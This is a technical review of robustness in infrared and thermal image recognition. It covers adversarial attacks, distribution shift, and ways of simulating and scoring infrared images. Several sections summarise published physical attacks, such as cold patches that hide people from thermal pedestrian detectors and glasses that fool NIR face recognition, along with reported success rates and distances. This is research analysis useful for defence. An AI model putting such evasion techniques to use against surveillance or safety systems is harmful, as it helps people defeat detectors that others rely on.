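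Of the 23 shifts, the ones that probably most resemble thermal images lowered robust accuracy more than average. For the CIFAR-10 networks, reduced contrast lowered it by 32 points, fog by 30, and CIFAR10-R, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, by 38. Thermal images combine low contrast with an unfamiliar appearance, so a loss of 18 points is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate, at least for a network with no thermal training.

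For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original photographs is a good guide to robust accuracy on the shifted ones. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the fitted lines are

natural shifts: after = 0.64 · before − 6.3
corruptions: after = 0.79 · before − 4.2

A network with 70% robust accuracy on the original photographs would score about 39% on the natural shifts and 51% on the corruptions. Even a network with 100% robust accuracy on the photographs would score only 58% and 75%. For ImageNet, the researchers predict that existing training methods can't exceed 43% under shift.

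These lines should not be extended to thermal cameras, because the relation was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and some changes in style. Under Gaussian noise, one network lost 46 points of robust accuracy, while the average network lost 9. Its results on clean photographs did not predict this drop. Thermal images have their own noise and low contrast, so the network ranked most robust on photographs may not be the most robust on them.

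Later studies still use other kinds of data. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the same benchmark, again with CIFAR-10. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests five detectors of manipulated faces on two video datasets. Adversarial training gave limited benefit when the dataset changed, and sometimes made results worse when training and test conditions differed most. However, these detectors look for faint traces of manipulation and may be more fragile than a classifier of cars and people.

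A developer could also start from an adversarially trained network and fine-tune it on thermal images. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies fine-tuned networks under attacks and shifts, such as the change from photographs to sketches. In the linear formula, fine-tuning should raise the margin on thermal images, but fine-tuning without attacks could also raise the L1 norm, so robust accuracy could rise or fall. None of *OODRobustBench*'s shifts involves an infrared camera, so its figures don't measure robustness on LWIR.

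### What eight grey levels mean in kelvin

If AGC stretches a scene with a temperature range of R evenly over 256 grey levels, and raw values rise in proportion to temperature, a change of k levels represents

ΔT = k · R / 255

A difference of one kelvin equals a difference of one degree Celsius. The table compares ΔT with sensor noise of 0.05 K, an illustrative value for an uncooled camera.

| Temperature range of the scene | Eight grey levels | Multiple of 0.05 K noise |
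|---|---|---|
| 5 K (foggy or overcast) | 0.16 K | 3 |
| 20 K (ordinary street) | 0.63 K | 13 |
| 80 K (street with a hot exhaust) | 2.5 K | 50 |

The same nominal attack thus corresponds to a temperature change 16 times as large in the last scene as in the first. Two papers can both report robust accuracy at 8/255 but have tested very different physical changes. With AGC methods that treat each part of the image separately, 8/255 can correspond to different temperature changes within a single image.

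The pattern reverses when the budget is fixed in kelvin. A change of 0.63 K covers 8 grey levels on the ordinary street, 32 on the foggy one and 2 on the one with the exhaust. Kelvin is the right unit for an attacker who warms or cools an object, whereas grey levels suit one who edits the image file. An attacker who changes an object's temperature can therefore alter the image more in a low-contrast scene, because the camera amplifies the change along with everything else.

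An attack can change the linear classifier's score much more than random noise of the same size, because the effects of noise on different pixels mostly cancel out. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation s, the score typically varies by s‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attack that changes each pixel by s can change the score by s‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, because every pixel's change moves the score in the same direction. For n pixels with equally large weights, the attack changes the score √n times as much as the noise typically does, which is 224 times for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real weights are unequal, which lowers the ratio, but an attack can still work when it is too faint to see against the noise.

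### Changing the file or changing the scene

The calculations so far concern digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the image after the camera has produced it. The attacker needs access to the software, the cable or the stored files, and can then set every pixel separately.

A physical attack changes the scene, for example by adding something warm or cold to a person's clothing. It needs no access to the system, but it has to survive the path from the surface to the 8-bit image. Heat spreads through materials and blurs fine patterns, and the camera blurs them further. If 640 pixels span a 50-degree view, each covers about 1.4 cm at 10 metres and 7 cm at 50 metres, so a pattern designed pixel by pixel would disappear as the person walked away. Non-uniformity correction and AGC also change the values before the classifier receives them.

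A physical attacker has no reason to keep the change small, because nobody can see a temperature difference without a thermal camera. In a scene with a 20 K range, a patch 10 K cooler than a jacket is 128 grey levels darker, which is 16 times the usual limit for digital attacks. If the patch is the coldest thing in view, it can also brighten the rest of the image, as cold sky does.

Robustness to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the other. *OODRobustBench* includes a comparable test on photographs, using six attacks that the networks had not trained on. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 70.8% under the familiar attack to an average of 35.8% under these six. Robust accuracy under the familiar attack was an excellent predictor of robust accuracy under unfamiliar attacks that also limit the size of each pixel change (R² = 0.98, where 1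 would be perfect), but a much poorer one for attacks that recolour or warp the image, or that limit a measure of visible difference (R² = 0.62). None of the six was a patch, which differs even more from a uniform limit on every pixel.

### Do attacks on visible images work on near-infrared ones?

An attacker without a thermal camera might design an attack on photographs and hope it also works on infrared images. Pomponi, Dántoni and colleagues (2023), in *Rearranging Pixels Is a Powerful Black-Box Attack*, tested this idea with near-infrared (NIR) images, which record mostly reflected light. Their dataset contains aligned visible and NIR pictures of 477 scenes in nine categories.

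The experiment used two ResNeXt-50 networks trained from random starting weights, one on the visible images and the other on the NIR images. Each attack on an image in one band used Wixle, which copies pixels from one place in the image to another and uses the network's gradients to choose which ones. If the attack worked, the same moves were made in the matching image from the other band, using that image's own pixel values, and the result was given to the other network.

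When the attack moved one pixel at a time, it was highly successful in its own band but had no effect in the other. When each step moved 10% of the pixels, or more than 17,000 in a 420 by 420 image, it also fooled the other band's network more often. Pomponi and colleagues think this is because moving more pixels makes it more likely that some of them matter to the second network too. They do not think the larger attack found weaknesses that the two networks share.

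If that is right, the result is weak evidence about transfer in the usual sense, because scrambling a tenth of an image damages it for any classifier. A useful control would be to move the same number of pixels at random. If that fooled the second network just as often, the attack on the first would have contributed nothing. The one-pixel result is more informative because that attack had to be precise, and it did not transfer.

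The test set has only about 48 scenes, 10% of the pairs, and the transfer test could include only those that the first network classified correctly and the attack then flipped. Each scene therefore changes the result by at least 2 percentage points. Separately trained networks also tend to have different weaknesses even within one band, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the sensor from the effect of changing the network. Testing the visible-light attack on a second network trained on visible images would help. Precise attacks should transfer less well to LWIR than they did to NIR, because reflected patterns mostly vanish in LWIR, but this is a guess.

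Pomponi and colleagues also found that networks trained on infrared images were generally more resistant to attacks that insert coloured pixels. *Evaluating adversarial attacks and defences in infrared deep learning monitoring systems* (2022), an earlier study by Spasiano, Gennaro and Scardapane, covers infrared images taken from drones. According to Pomponi and colleagues, it examined how well attacks work on these images and how to make the models more robust.

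### Is near-infrared inherently safer?

One argument is that losing colour should make infrared systems safer, because their images have fewer values for an attacker to change and vary less from shot to shot. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) instead claims that near-infrared (NIR) systems are more brittle than visible-light ones, because colour and texture tend to disappear under infrared lamps and leave the detector with less information.

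The linear formula contains both effects. Suppose a classifier gives the red, green and blue values of one pixel weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. An attacker who can change the three values separately can lower the margin by 1.0 · ε. If all three must be equal, as in a single-channel image copied three times, the weights combine to 0.2 and the attacker can lower the margin by only 0.2 · ε. But the object's contribution to the margin is also weighted by 0.2, and any evidence from its colour is lost. The classifier becomes safer only if the attack's effect shrinks by a larger factor than the margin does.

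Cohen and Sharif's *Accessorize in the Dark* tested the security of NIR face recognition. Six models compared a face in an NIR image with a gallery of visible photographs and picked the closest match. Without an attack, all six were between 91% and 99.9% accurate. The researchers, who had full access to the models, then designed patterns for a pair of glasses that covered 8% of the image. A "dodging" attack succeeded if the model matched the wearer to anyone else, while an "impersonation" attack required a match to one particular person.

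Digital dodging succeeded every time against every model. Digital impersonation succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against the five undefended models and 53% of the time against the sixth, which was adversarially trained.

For the physical test, three people wore printed versions of the glasses, and the researchers took ten pictures per attack.

| Physical attacks (%) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
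| Five undefended models, range | 93–100 | 67–100 |
| Adversarially trained model | 97 | 37 |
| Average of all six | 98 | 78 |

The lowest dodging rate in the abstract is 96.66%, but the rate for one undefended model was 93.33%. More important, each model's figure comes from only 30 pictures of three people. The 37% success rate against the adversarially trained model reflects ten successes out of ten for one wearer, none for the second and one for the third, so the protection may depend heavily on who is attacking and whom they want to impersonate.

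An attacker without access to the model would succeed less often. Digital dodging patterns made for one LightCNN model fooled other models in the family 69% to 100% of the time, but only 23% to 63% of the time once printed and worn. When worn patterns were transferred between LightCNN and a different type of network, their success rate was mostly close to zero.

The experiment clearly shows that NIR face recognition is not inherently safe. It doesn't show whether NIR is safer than visible light, because Cohen and Sharif didn't run comparable attacks on visible images. The same glasses probably wouldn't work against an LWIR camera, which barely registers printed patterns.

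Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models*, compared the two bands, but used a different kind of attack. They trained networks to label satellite images pixel by pixel, using visible light, NIR or both, and poisoned 10% of the training images. In two versions of the attack, the network learned to label trees as buildings when the picture contained a small black shape. In the third, training pictures had foliage in place of buildings. At test time, the attacker only needed to add the shape or the foliage.

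| Attack success rate (%) | NIR only | Visible only | Both, combined at the input | Both, combined later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black line | 92.1 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| Black square | 92.8 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Foliage texture | 88.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

All the attacks worked about equally well. The NIR network was 0.3 to 1.6 points better than the visible one, a lead that Bishoff and colleagues call extremely small. The figures are too close together to support their conclusion that adding a band improves performance at the expense of robustness. The network that combined the bands late was no more vulnerable to the black square than the NIR network was. Poisoning tests whether a network learns a planted rule, and a network that learns well from any sensor will learn that rule too. We can therefore infer almost nothing from it about robustness to changes made after training.

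Their tests with snow and haze showed larger differences. Averaged over five levels of snow, the NIR network had a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 60%, compared with 46% for the visible-light network. In haze, the scores were 67% and 47%. Part of this advantage comes from the test design, because the researchers made both disturbances weaker in the NIR band. This correction is sensible, since fresh snow reflects less NIR than visible light and NIR passes through haze more easily, but its values would be different for LWIR.

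### Physical attacks on thermal detectors

Published physical attacks on thermal cameras mainly target person detectors, though researchers have also attacked infrared vision-language models. The early attacks used powered heat sources, first small light bulbs and then heating elements in clothing, while later ones used insulating materials or warm and cold patches that need no power. Most of the early designs required full knowledge of the detector, but HOTCOLD Block, a wearable arrangement of warm and cold patches, needed only the detector's outputs. The attacker had to design each arrangement for a particular person, pose or scene, which limited its practical use.

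Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, removed that limit with a universal attack, a single pattern of cold patches meant to work on anyone. The patches have smooth outlines because heat can't reproduce the fine texture that attacks on photographs often use. The researchers searched for the shape that most lowered the detector's confidence when simulated on many thermal images of pedestrians, with creased clothing, movement and noise also simulated. They did not need access to the detector's parameters.

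The study tested nine detectors, all trained on the first release of FLIR (FLIRv1) without adversarial training. The tests included only people more than 120 pixels tall. The attack success rate is the share of people detected before the attack whom the detector no longer reported with a confidence of at least 0.5 afterward. The table gives averages over the nine detectors, both for patterns made for each dataset and for patterns made for FLIRv1 and reused unchanged.

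| Average attack success rate (%) | Pattern made for this dataset | Pattern made for FLIRv1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLIRv1 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| FLIRv2 | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| LLVIP | 72.1 | 65.9 |
| MFNet | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| M3FD | 52.6 | 46.3 |

The attack did worst on M3FD, both with reused patterns and with patterns made specifically for that dataset, so the people in M3FD seem harder to hide from these detectors in general. Hu and colleagues attribute the reused patterns' poor results to M3FD's more varied weather and recording conditions, but reuse lowered the success rate by about 6 points there, much the same as on FLIRv2 and LLVIP. For YOLOv3, the detector they used for most of their comparisons, the drop on M3FD was smaller, from 35.7% with a pattern made for that dataset to 34.3% with the reused one.

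The first column is also the closest thing to a test of the margin argument on real thermal images. The detectors were trained only on FLIRv1, so the other datasets are shifted data for them, and the attack was more successful on three of the four. Smaller margins would produce this result, because a weaker attack is enough to make a detector miss a person when it is less confident on images from an unfamiliar camera. The measure excludes people the detector missed before the attack, so the full loss would be greater. But the datasets also differ in the size and temperature of the people, and M3FD does not follow the trend.

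The attack's success rate varied more between detectors than between datasets. On FLIRv1 it was 89.9% against Faster R-CNN and 20.2% against DETR. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate all parts of an image to each other, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this reduces the effect of a local disturbance. DETR's advantage is unreliable, however, as the attack succeeded against it 61.5% of the time on LLVIP.

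Against YOLOX on LLVIP, the pattern made for LLVIP succeeded 53.5% of the time, while the pattern reused from FLIRv1 succeeded 94.3% of the time. The search for the LLVIP pattern must have missed much better ones, so the success rates in the table are lower bounds on what such an attack could achieve.

Some of the effect may depend little on the patches' shape. When Hu and colleagues replaced their search method with random search, the success rate against YOLOv3 fell only from 62.4% to 55.4%. Covering part of a warm body with something cold removes much of the heat signal a thermal detector uses, whatever the patch's shape. Testing unoptimised cold patches of the same area would show how much the design contributes. If they worked nearly as well, that would be more worrying in one respect, because a wet coat or a cold rucksack could hide a person by accident.

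Hu and colleagues also adapted HOTCOLD Block to the universal setting. When patterns were made separately for each of the five datasets, it averaged about 45% against YOLOv3, compared with 55% for the new attack. When patterns were made only for FLIRv1, HOTCOLD Block averaged 36% and the new attack 52%, though the 52% includes results on FLIRv1 and drops to 49% without them. HOTCOLD Block was designed to be fitted to each case, so these scores understate how well its original form can perform.

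In the physical test, people wore the patches in front of a thermal camera. The attack succeeded 92.6% of the time against YOLOv3, the only one of the nine detectors tested this way, with 100% success at distances up to 6 metres and 85% at 8.4 metres. The success rate against the same detector in the digital test on FLIRv1 was 62.4%, so the wearers and distances in the physical test were probably easier for the attack than those in the dataset. The distances would suit a camera at a door or a fence. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 8.4 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a driving system would have to detect people from much further away, where the patches cover fewer pixels and, based on the trend in these results, work less well.

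## How are simulated infrared images made, and what do they leave out?

Thermal datasets are small. *SC-Diff* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of M3FD, FLIR and KAIST with about 4,200, 5,100 and 10,800 aligned pairs of visible and infrared images, respectively, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs. *Text2Thermal* (Qazi, Lall and Mukherjee, 2026) attributes the shortage to the price of thermal sensors, the work of calibrating them and the difficulty of labelling images with so little texture.

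Simulation avoids much of this work by reusing labels. If software makes a street photograph look like an infrared image without moving anything, the boxes people drew on the photograph still fit. Zhang and colleagues converted 3,475 labelled street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset this way. Simulation also lets researchers reuse photograph benchmarks, which already have trained networks and published scores to compare with, as in the altered CIFAR-10 images and Infrared-COCO.

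### Fixed pixel operations

The simplest method applies the same formulas to every photograph. It usually begins by combining the three colours into one grey level:

grey = 0.299 · R + 0.587 · G + 0.114 · B

The software then lowers the contrast and blurs the result, and may also invert it or add noise. This method needs no infrared data and no training, and anyone can reproduce it exactly.

The simulated images resemble thermal images in their lack of colour, low contrast and soft edges, but their pixel values still come from reflected light. Testing a classifier on them therefore measures its accuracy on grey, blurred photographs. A black shirt with a grey level of 20 and a white one with a grey level of 235 are still more than 100 levels apart after the contrast is halved, although an LWIR camera would show them as nearly equal if their temperatures matched. Shadows and printed logos also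 remain, and the heat of a warm engine doesn't appear.

Some researchers vary the formula at random. XoFTR, a system that matches visible and thermal images, applies randomised cosine functions to photographs, according to *ThermalGen* (Xiao, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). A cosine both rises and falls, so it can reverse the contrast between some grey levels and preserve it between others. That may teach a network not to depend on which side of an edge is brighter, but the reversals are unrelated to heat.

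### Learned translation from photographs

A translation network learns from examples how infrared images tend to look. The older kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G turns a photograph x into an infrared-looking image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real infrared images.

Pix2Pix, from 2017, needs aligned pairs, so that each photograph x has a real infrared partner y. Its generator minimises

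loss = adversarial loss + λ · average of |G(x) − y|

The adversarial loss is lower when the discriminator classifies the output as real. The other term keeps each pixel close to its value in the real image, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

CycleGAN, also from 2017, works without paired images. It trains a second generator F to turn infrared images back into photographs, and penalises the difference between a photograph x and F(G(x)). This helps to preserve the layout, but it also encourages G to leave traces of paint colour in its output. A real thermal image doesn't record paint colour, so F can recover it only from such traces. Xiao and colleagues found that CycleGAN's outputs resembled greyscale photographs, which is what this incentive would produce.

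Most recent translators use diffusion. During training, the software mixes a real infrared image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the image gradually disappears into noise. A network receives the noisy image and the matching photograph, and learns to predict the noise. To translate a new photograph, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To save computation, most of these models work on a compressed version of the image. For example, an image of 512 by 512 pixels might become 64 by 64 positions with four values each.

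ThermalGen uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Xiao and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 samples from many datasets and gave each dataset a learned "style" that represents its camera, viewpoint and conditions. The user chooses a style when generating an image. *F-ViTA* (2025) can turn the same photograph into a long-wave, mid-wave or near-infrared image, depending on a written instruction.

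Mao, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *PID*, tried to build physics into the training. Their complaint was that earlier translators treated infrared as a style, and so produced trees hotter than cars or pedestrians colder than the street at night. They first trained a network to split real infrared images S into three parts:

S ≈ e · T + (1 − e) · V · Ŝ

As before, e is emissivity, but T here is the object's blackbody radiation. The term V · Ŝ estimates the radiation from the surroundings by mixing average values from the image. The diffusion model has two extra losses. One is large when the splitting network cannot rebuild the generated image from its parts, and the other is large when those parts differ from the parts of the real image.

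But the same image can be split into temperature T, emissivity e and surroundings in more than one way. A signal of 0.5 could come from a blackbody with T = 0.5, or from a surface with e = 0.5, T = 0.8 and surroundings at 0.2. The splitting network is trained only on how well it rebuilds the image, without measured temperatures or emissivities, so a good reconstruction does not prove that its T is right. The losses can still discourage images that don't look like real infrared ones.

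### How researchers score translated images

Researchers usually report four measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares a generated image with the real one pixel by pixel. For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

where MSE is the mean squared error. A PSNR of 20 decibels (dB) means a typical error of 25.5 grey levels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in a network trained on photographs, so lower is better.

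The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, without matching them up. It takes 2,048 features per image from Inception v3, another network trained on photographs, and calculates

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ Σ_g)^½ )

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real (r) and generated (g) sets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better.

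Zhang and colleagues compared translators on real pairs of visible and infrared images. Their own model, SC-Diff, is a diffusion model that takes both the photograph and a map of the objects in it, produced by the segmentation model SAM3. The map strengthens the network's links between parts of the image that belong to the same category, which helps keep outlines intact.

| Translator | Type | M3FD, PSNR (dB) | M3FD, LPIPS | M3FD, FID | KAIST, PSNR (dB) | KAIST, FID |
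|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pix | Paired GAN | 18.07 | 0.353 | 160.85 | 19.35 | 169.82 |
| CycleGAN | Unpaired GAN | 15.12 | 0.356 | 115.10 | 17.83 | 74.74 |
| F-ViTA | Diffusion | 17.96 | 0.222 | 76.46 | 19.02 | 68.72 |
| PID | Diffusion with physics losses | 20.62 | 0.214 | 93.85 | 24.25 | 45.13 |
| SC-Diff | Diffusion with object map | 20.63 | 0.181 | 62.91 | 23.49 | 27.98 |

The diffusion models are clearly better on FID, but F-ViTA's PSNR is slightly lower than Pix2Pix's on both datasets. Even SC-Diff's 20.63 dB on M3FD corresponds to a typical error of about 24 grey levels.

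In Mao and colleagues' experiments on KAIST, using both physics losses lowered FID from 64.5 to 51.7 but raised PSNR only from 23.3 to 23.6 dB. The generated images as a group became more like real infrared images, but each one came hardly any closer to the real infrared image it was supposed to match.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues tested DiffV2IR, another diffusion model, at 256 by 256 pixels and got an FID of 37.7 on M3FD after fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues quote 70.3 from an earlier publication. FID is also unreliable for small test sets. The M3FD test set that Zhang and colleagues used has 650 images, too few to determine the covariance of 2,048 features.

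### Rendering from 3D models

A renderer starts from a 3D model of the scene and needs no photograph. The user assigns each surface a temperature and an emissivity, and the software calculates the emitted and reflected radiation that would reach the camera.

Many researchers model the air between the scene and the camera with MODTRAN, a program that Spectral Sciences, Inc. and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed. It calculates how much radiation the air transmits and emits along a line of sight, from ultraviolet to LWIR, as *Ill-posed Surface Emissivity Retrieval from Multi-Geometry Hyperspectral Images* (2021) describes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) also lists ATRAN, a module that models transmission from altitude, temperature, pressure and gas concentrations.

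A simulation can model the atmosphere accurately but still misrepresent the scene. *Set-Based Transformer for Atmospheric Compensation in Standoff LWIR Hyperspectral Imaging* (2026) combines MODTRAN with tens of thousands of atmospheric profiles, but gives every target an emissivity of 0.95 and one of seven temperatures between 280 and 310 K. That is reasonable for studying the atmosphere, but a classifier trained on such data would have no examples of the reflections from polished metal.

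*A System for the Generation of Synthetic Wide Area Aerial Surveillance Imagery* (2018) describes each step of one simulator. The simulator stores temperatures as colours in a special palette, converts them into the number of photons emitted in the chosen band, and adds the effects of the atmosphere. A sensor model then imitates lens distortion, blur, darkening towards the corners, the size and efficiency of the detectors, their uneven gain and offset, and the conversion to digital values. The simulator leaves out automatic gain control (AGC), which users need to add to get 8-bit images.

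Even this simulator derives most of its background temperatures from the brightness and colour of the visible scene, after removing shadows and similar effects. Its targets can have realistic heat patterns while the background is closer to a recoloured photograph.

Rendering can show the same vehicle hot or cold from any angle, with perfect labels. But the images include only the heat their makers modeled. Qazi and colleagues point out that someone has to build each scene by hand, which limits variety.

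A dataset of military vehicles shows how a very large set can still have little variety. Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training*, used 116,640 synthetic infrared images of an armoured personnel carrier, a tank and a truck. Each vehicle appears in 18 combinations of background and thermal signature, from 360 compass directions and six elevations:

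3 × 18 × 360 × 6 = 116,640

Neighbouring views differ by one degree, so many of the images are near-duplicates, and there are only 54 combinations of vehicle, background and heat pattern. A random split would have put almost identical images in the training and test sets. Arif and colleagues instead held out three thermal signatures per vehicle for testing, and checked by eye that the backgrounds in the test images did not resemble those in the training set.

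With standard training, four networks averaged between 67% and 75% accuracy on the held-out signatures. VGG11's results had a standard deviation of 13 points over ten runs. When Arif and colleagues trained networks to produce the same internal features whether the background was present or masked out, the best result rose to 93%. Much of the original error therefore probably came from networks learning to rely on the backgrounds, which is easy when there are so few of them.

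The images use 16 bits per pixel, but their values run only from about 400 to 4,000. Converting that range to 8 bits would merge about 14 raw values into each grey level. The researchers kept the raw values, subtracted the mean value of the vehicle's own pixels and scaled the result. Calculating that mean uses a vehicle mask, which a real camera does not supply. The dataset description does not include the wavelength band or the rendering software, so it is unclear how well the images represent LWIR.

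### A colour-to-infrared mapping fitted to measurements

A surface's visible colour affects its temperature in sunlight. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this in *CDUPatch* to design a printed patch that attacks visible and infrared detectors at once. They needed to know how each printed colour would appear in an infrared image.

They printed colour gradients on foam boards and photographed them with synchronised visible and infrared cameras under stable lighting. Each pixel then had a colour and a measured infrared grey level. A small three-layer network f learned to predict the grey level yᵢ from the three colour values xᵢ by minimising

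loss = average of ( f(xᵢ) − yᵢ )²

The network is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how changing a printed colour would affect the infrared detector. It learns the brightness differences from real measurements instead of using a fixed formula. In those measurements, green absorbed more heat than red, and black more than white.

Long and colleagues explain the effect with a heat balance:

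T_surface = ( aG / (eσ) + T_air⁴ )^¼

Here a is the share of sunlight absorbed, G is the sunlight per square metre, e is the emissivity and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. They give a as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. In 20 °C air with 800 watts of sunlight per square metre and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula puts the black surface at about 108 °C and the white one at 46 °C. These temperatures are too high because the formula ignores cooling by moving air. If air did all the cooling and removed 24 watts per square metre per degree, as in the earlier pavement example, the black surface would settle at about 50 °C and the white one at about 27 °C.

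This error does not affect the network, which learned from measured values. But those values hold for one material in one set of conditions. A breeze would shrink the temperature differences, and a thin steel panel would warm at a different rate from foam. Two inks that look identical can also absorb different amounts of near-infrared sunlight, which carries about half of the Sun's energy.

The printed board's infrared pattern should fade at night. Long and colleagues argue that solar radiation is present in sunny and cloudy weather, but this is true only by day, and two of their datasets, LLVIP and DroneVehicle, include night images. Pasting the predicted daytime pattern into those images simulates an attack that the board could not produce.

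### Two cars and one photograph

Suppose two identical cars stand in identical light. One has just arrived and its bonnet is at 60 °C, while the other has been parked for hours and its bonnet is at 20 °C. If the bonnets were blackbodies, the ratio of their total emission would be

(333.15 / 293.15)⁴ ≈ 1.67

Between 8 and 14 micrometres, the hot bonnet emits about 1.76 times as much radiation as the cold one. In a scene that runs from 10 to 60 °C, simple automatic gain control (AGC) would give the hot bonnet a grey level of 255 and the cold one 51. The photographs of the two cars are the same, so any fixed method of converting them produces the same simulated infrared image for both.

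Information theory states the limit in general form. Let T be the true temperatures, X the photograph and Z an image computed from X, possibly with random noise that has nothing to do with the scene. Then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the photograph cannot increase the information it contains about the temperatures.

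A photograph contains some clues to temperature. Snow on a bonnet suggests that the engine is cold, and people have warm skin whatever the weather. A translation model trained on real pairs of visible and infrared images learns such regularities, which is why its images can look convincing. It cannot recover temperature differences that left no visible trace.

A diffusion model can produce a hot or a cold bonnet depending on the starting noise. If half of the cars in its training data had hot bonnets, it may reproduce that proportion overall, but its accuracy for any particular car would be no better than chance.

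The error can also affect the rest of the image, because automatic gain control (AGC) darkens everything else when the bonnet is hot, as it did with the exhaust pipe. The translator would therefore need the bonnet's temperature to show a nearby pedestrian's face at the right brightness.

How much this matters depends on the label. Both vehicles are cars, so simulated images with any plausible temperature may be useful for training or testing a classifier of vehicle types, provided that they cover the real range of temperatures. If the label is "recently driven", the simulated images in this example are useless, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

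### Adding temperature from another source

Some newer methods supply the missing information separately. Fang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Solar-Conditioned Flow Matching for Multitemporal Aerial Visible-to-Infrared Image Translation*, adapted ThermalGen to aerial images and gave it the Sun's elevation, the drone's altitude and a "thermal phase clock", which counts the hours since sunrise, including through the night. This lets the model distinguish morning from afternoon, when the Sun can be at the same height but the ground has absorbed different amounts of heat. The model can then turn one photograph into different infrared images for different hours.

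Time of day explains much of the variation in roofs and roads, but it does not indicate which car has just arrived. Text2Thermal lets the user supply that information in a prompt describing the scene and weather, the objects, their materials and whether each one is giving off heat. The captions used in training draw on real thermal images as well as photographs. A prompt can make one car's bonnet hot and another's cold, but the result matches reality only if the user knows which is which. If another model wrote the prompt from the photograph alone, that information would again be missing.

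Starting from a real infrared image avoids the problem because the camera has already recorded the heat. Arif and Mahalanobis (2020), in *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-Wave Infrared Images Using Deep Learning*, trained a network to take one real mid-wave image of a vehicle and generate views from other angles. They then trained a classifier on eight vehicle types, using only generated images for one of them. Accuracy on real images was 68%, compared with 79% when all the training images were real. They report few errors for the vehicle trained on generated images, so most of the drop must have come from the other seven. The generated images may have made it harder for the classifier to distinguish those seven from that vehicle. The network can also generate the wrong heat pattern for a side of the vehicle that was hidden in the original image.

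### Why similarity scores miss wrong temperatures

PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so a large error in a small area has little effect on it. Suppose a generated image of 640 by 512 pixels has a PSNR of 20.6 dB, about the best result on M3FD. If a distant bonnet of 18 by 18 pixels is then wrong by 204 grey levels, the full difference between the hot and cold cars, the PSNR falls only to 20.3 dB.

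PSNR also favours predicting the average of the possible values over guessing one of them. If half of the bonnets are at grey level 255 and half at 51, always predicting 153 gives an error of 102 levels every time. Choosing 255 or 51 at random is right half of the time and wrong by 204 levels otherwise, which doubles the mean squared error. Predicting 153 therefore scores 3 dB higher on those pixels, although it represents 40 °C, a temperature that none of the bonnets has.

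PID's results on FLIR also show that smoother images can have a higher PSNR. Images made with five denoising steps were smoother than those made with 200 and had a higher PSNR (18.2 dB compared with 17.7 dB), but their FID was much worse (107.8 compared with 78.0).

FID has the opposite weakness. A translator could give every hot car a cold bonnet and every cold car a hot one and still get a near-perfect FID, as long as the overall proportions and everything else stayed realistic. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS require real infrared partners, which don't exist for simulated versions of photograph benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues could use only FID to score their Cityscapes images directly.

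Fang and colleagues showed the problem on real data. They compared three versions of the same model and also measured how far the average brightness of generated images strayed from the expected trend at hours missing from the training data.

| Information given to the model | PSNR, daytime (dB) | PSNR, night (dB) | FID | Brightness error at unseen hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 18.33 | 19.95 | 99.72 | 34.7 |
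| Photograph and clock hour | 18.03 | 19.72 | 102.05 | 25.1 |
| Photograph, Sun, thermal phase and altitude | 18.41 | 19.89 | 96.12 | 15.7 |

The two versions have almost the same PSNR, but the photograph-only version has more than twice the brightness error of the full one. One possible reason for the similar PSNR is that the photographs indicated roughly when the infrared images were taken, because the night pairs used a stitched aerial map instead of ordinary camera frames. The brightness error is an estimate, since the expected trend comes from interpolating between recorded hours at a single site.

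When Fang and colleagues gave Pix2Pix the same extra information, its brightness error fell from 34.1 to 21.6, but its PSNR worsened from 19.0 to 17.1 dB and its FID worsened from 127 to 219. Choosing a version by PSNR and FID would therefore have meant choosing the one that ignores the time of day.

Good scores can still indicate that images are useful for training. Zhang and colleagues added Cityscapes images translated to infrared to the training sets of four detectors, then tested the detectors on real infrared images from M3FD and FLIR. On both datasets, SC-Diff's images helped most, followed by F-ViTA's and then PID's. FID on the translated images gave the same order, but PSNR on M3FD ranked PID well ahead of F-ViTA. Three translators are too few to establish a rule, and a detector can benefit from sharp outlines even if the temperatures inside them are wrong.

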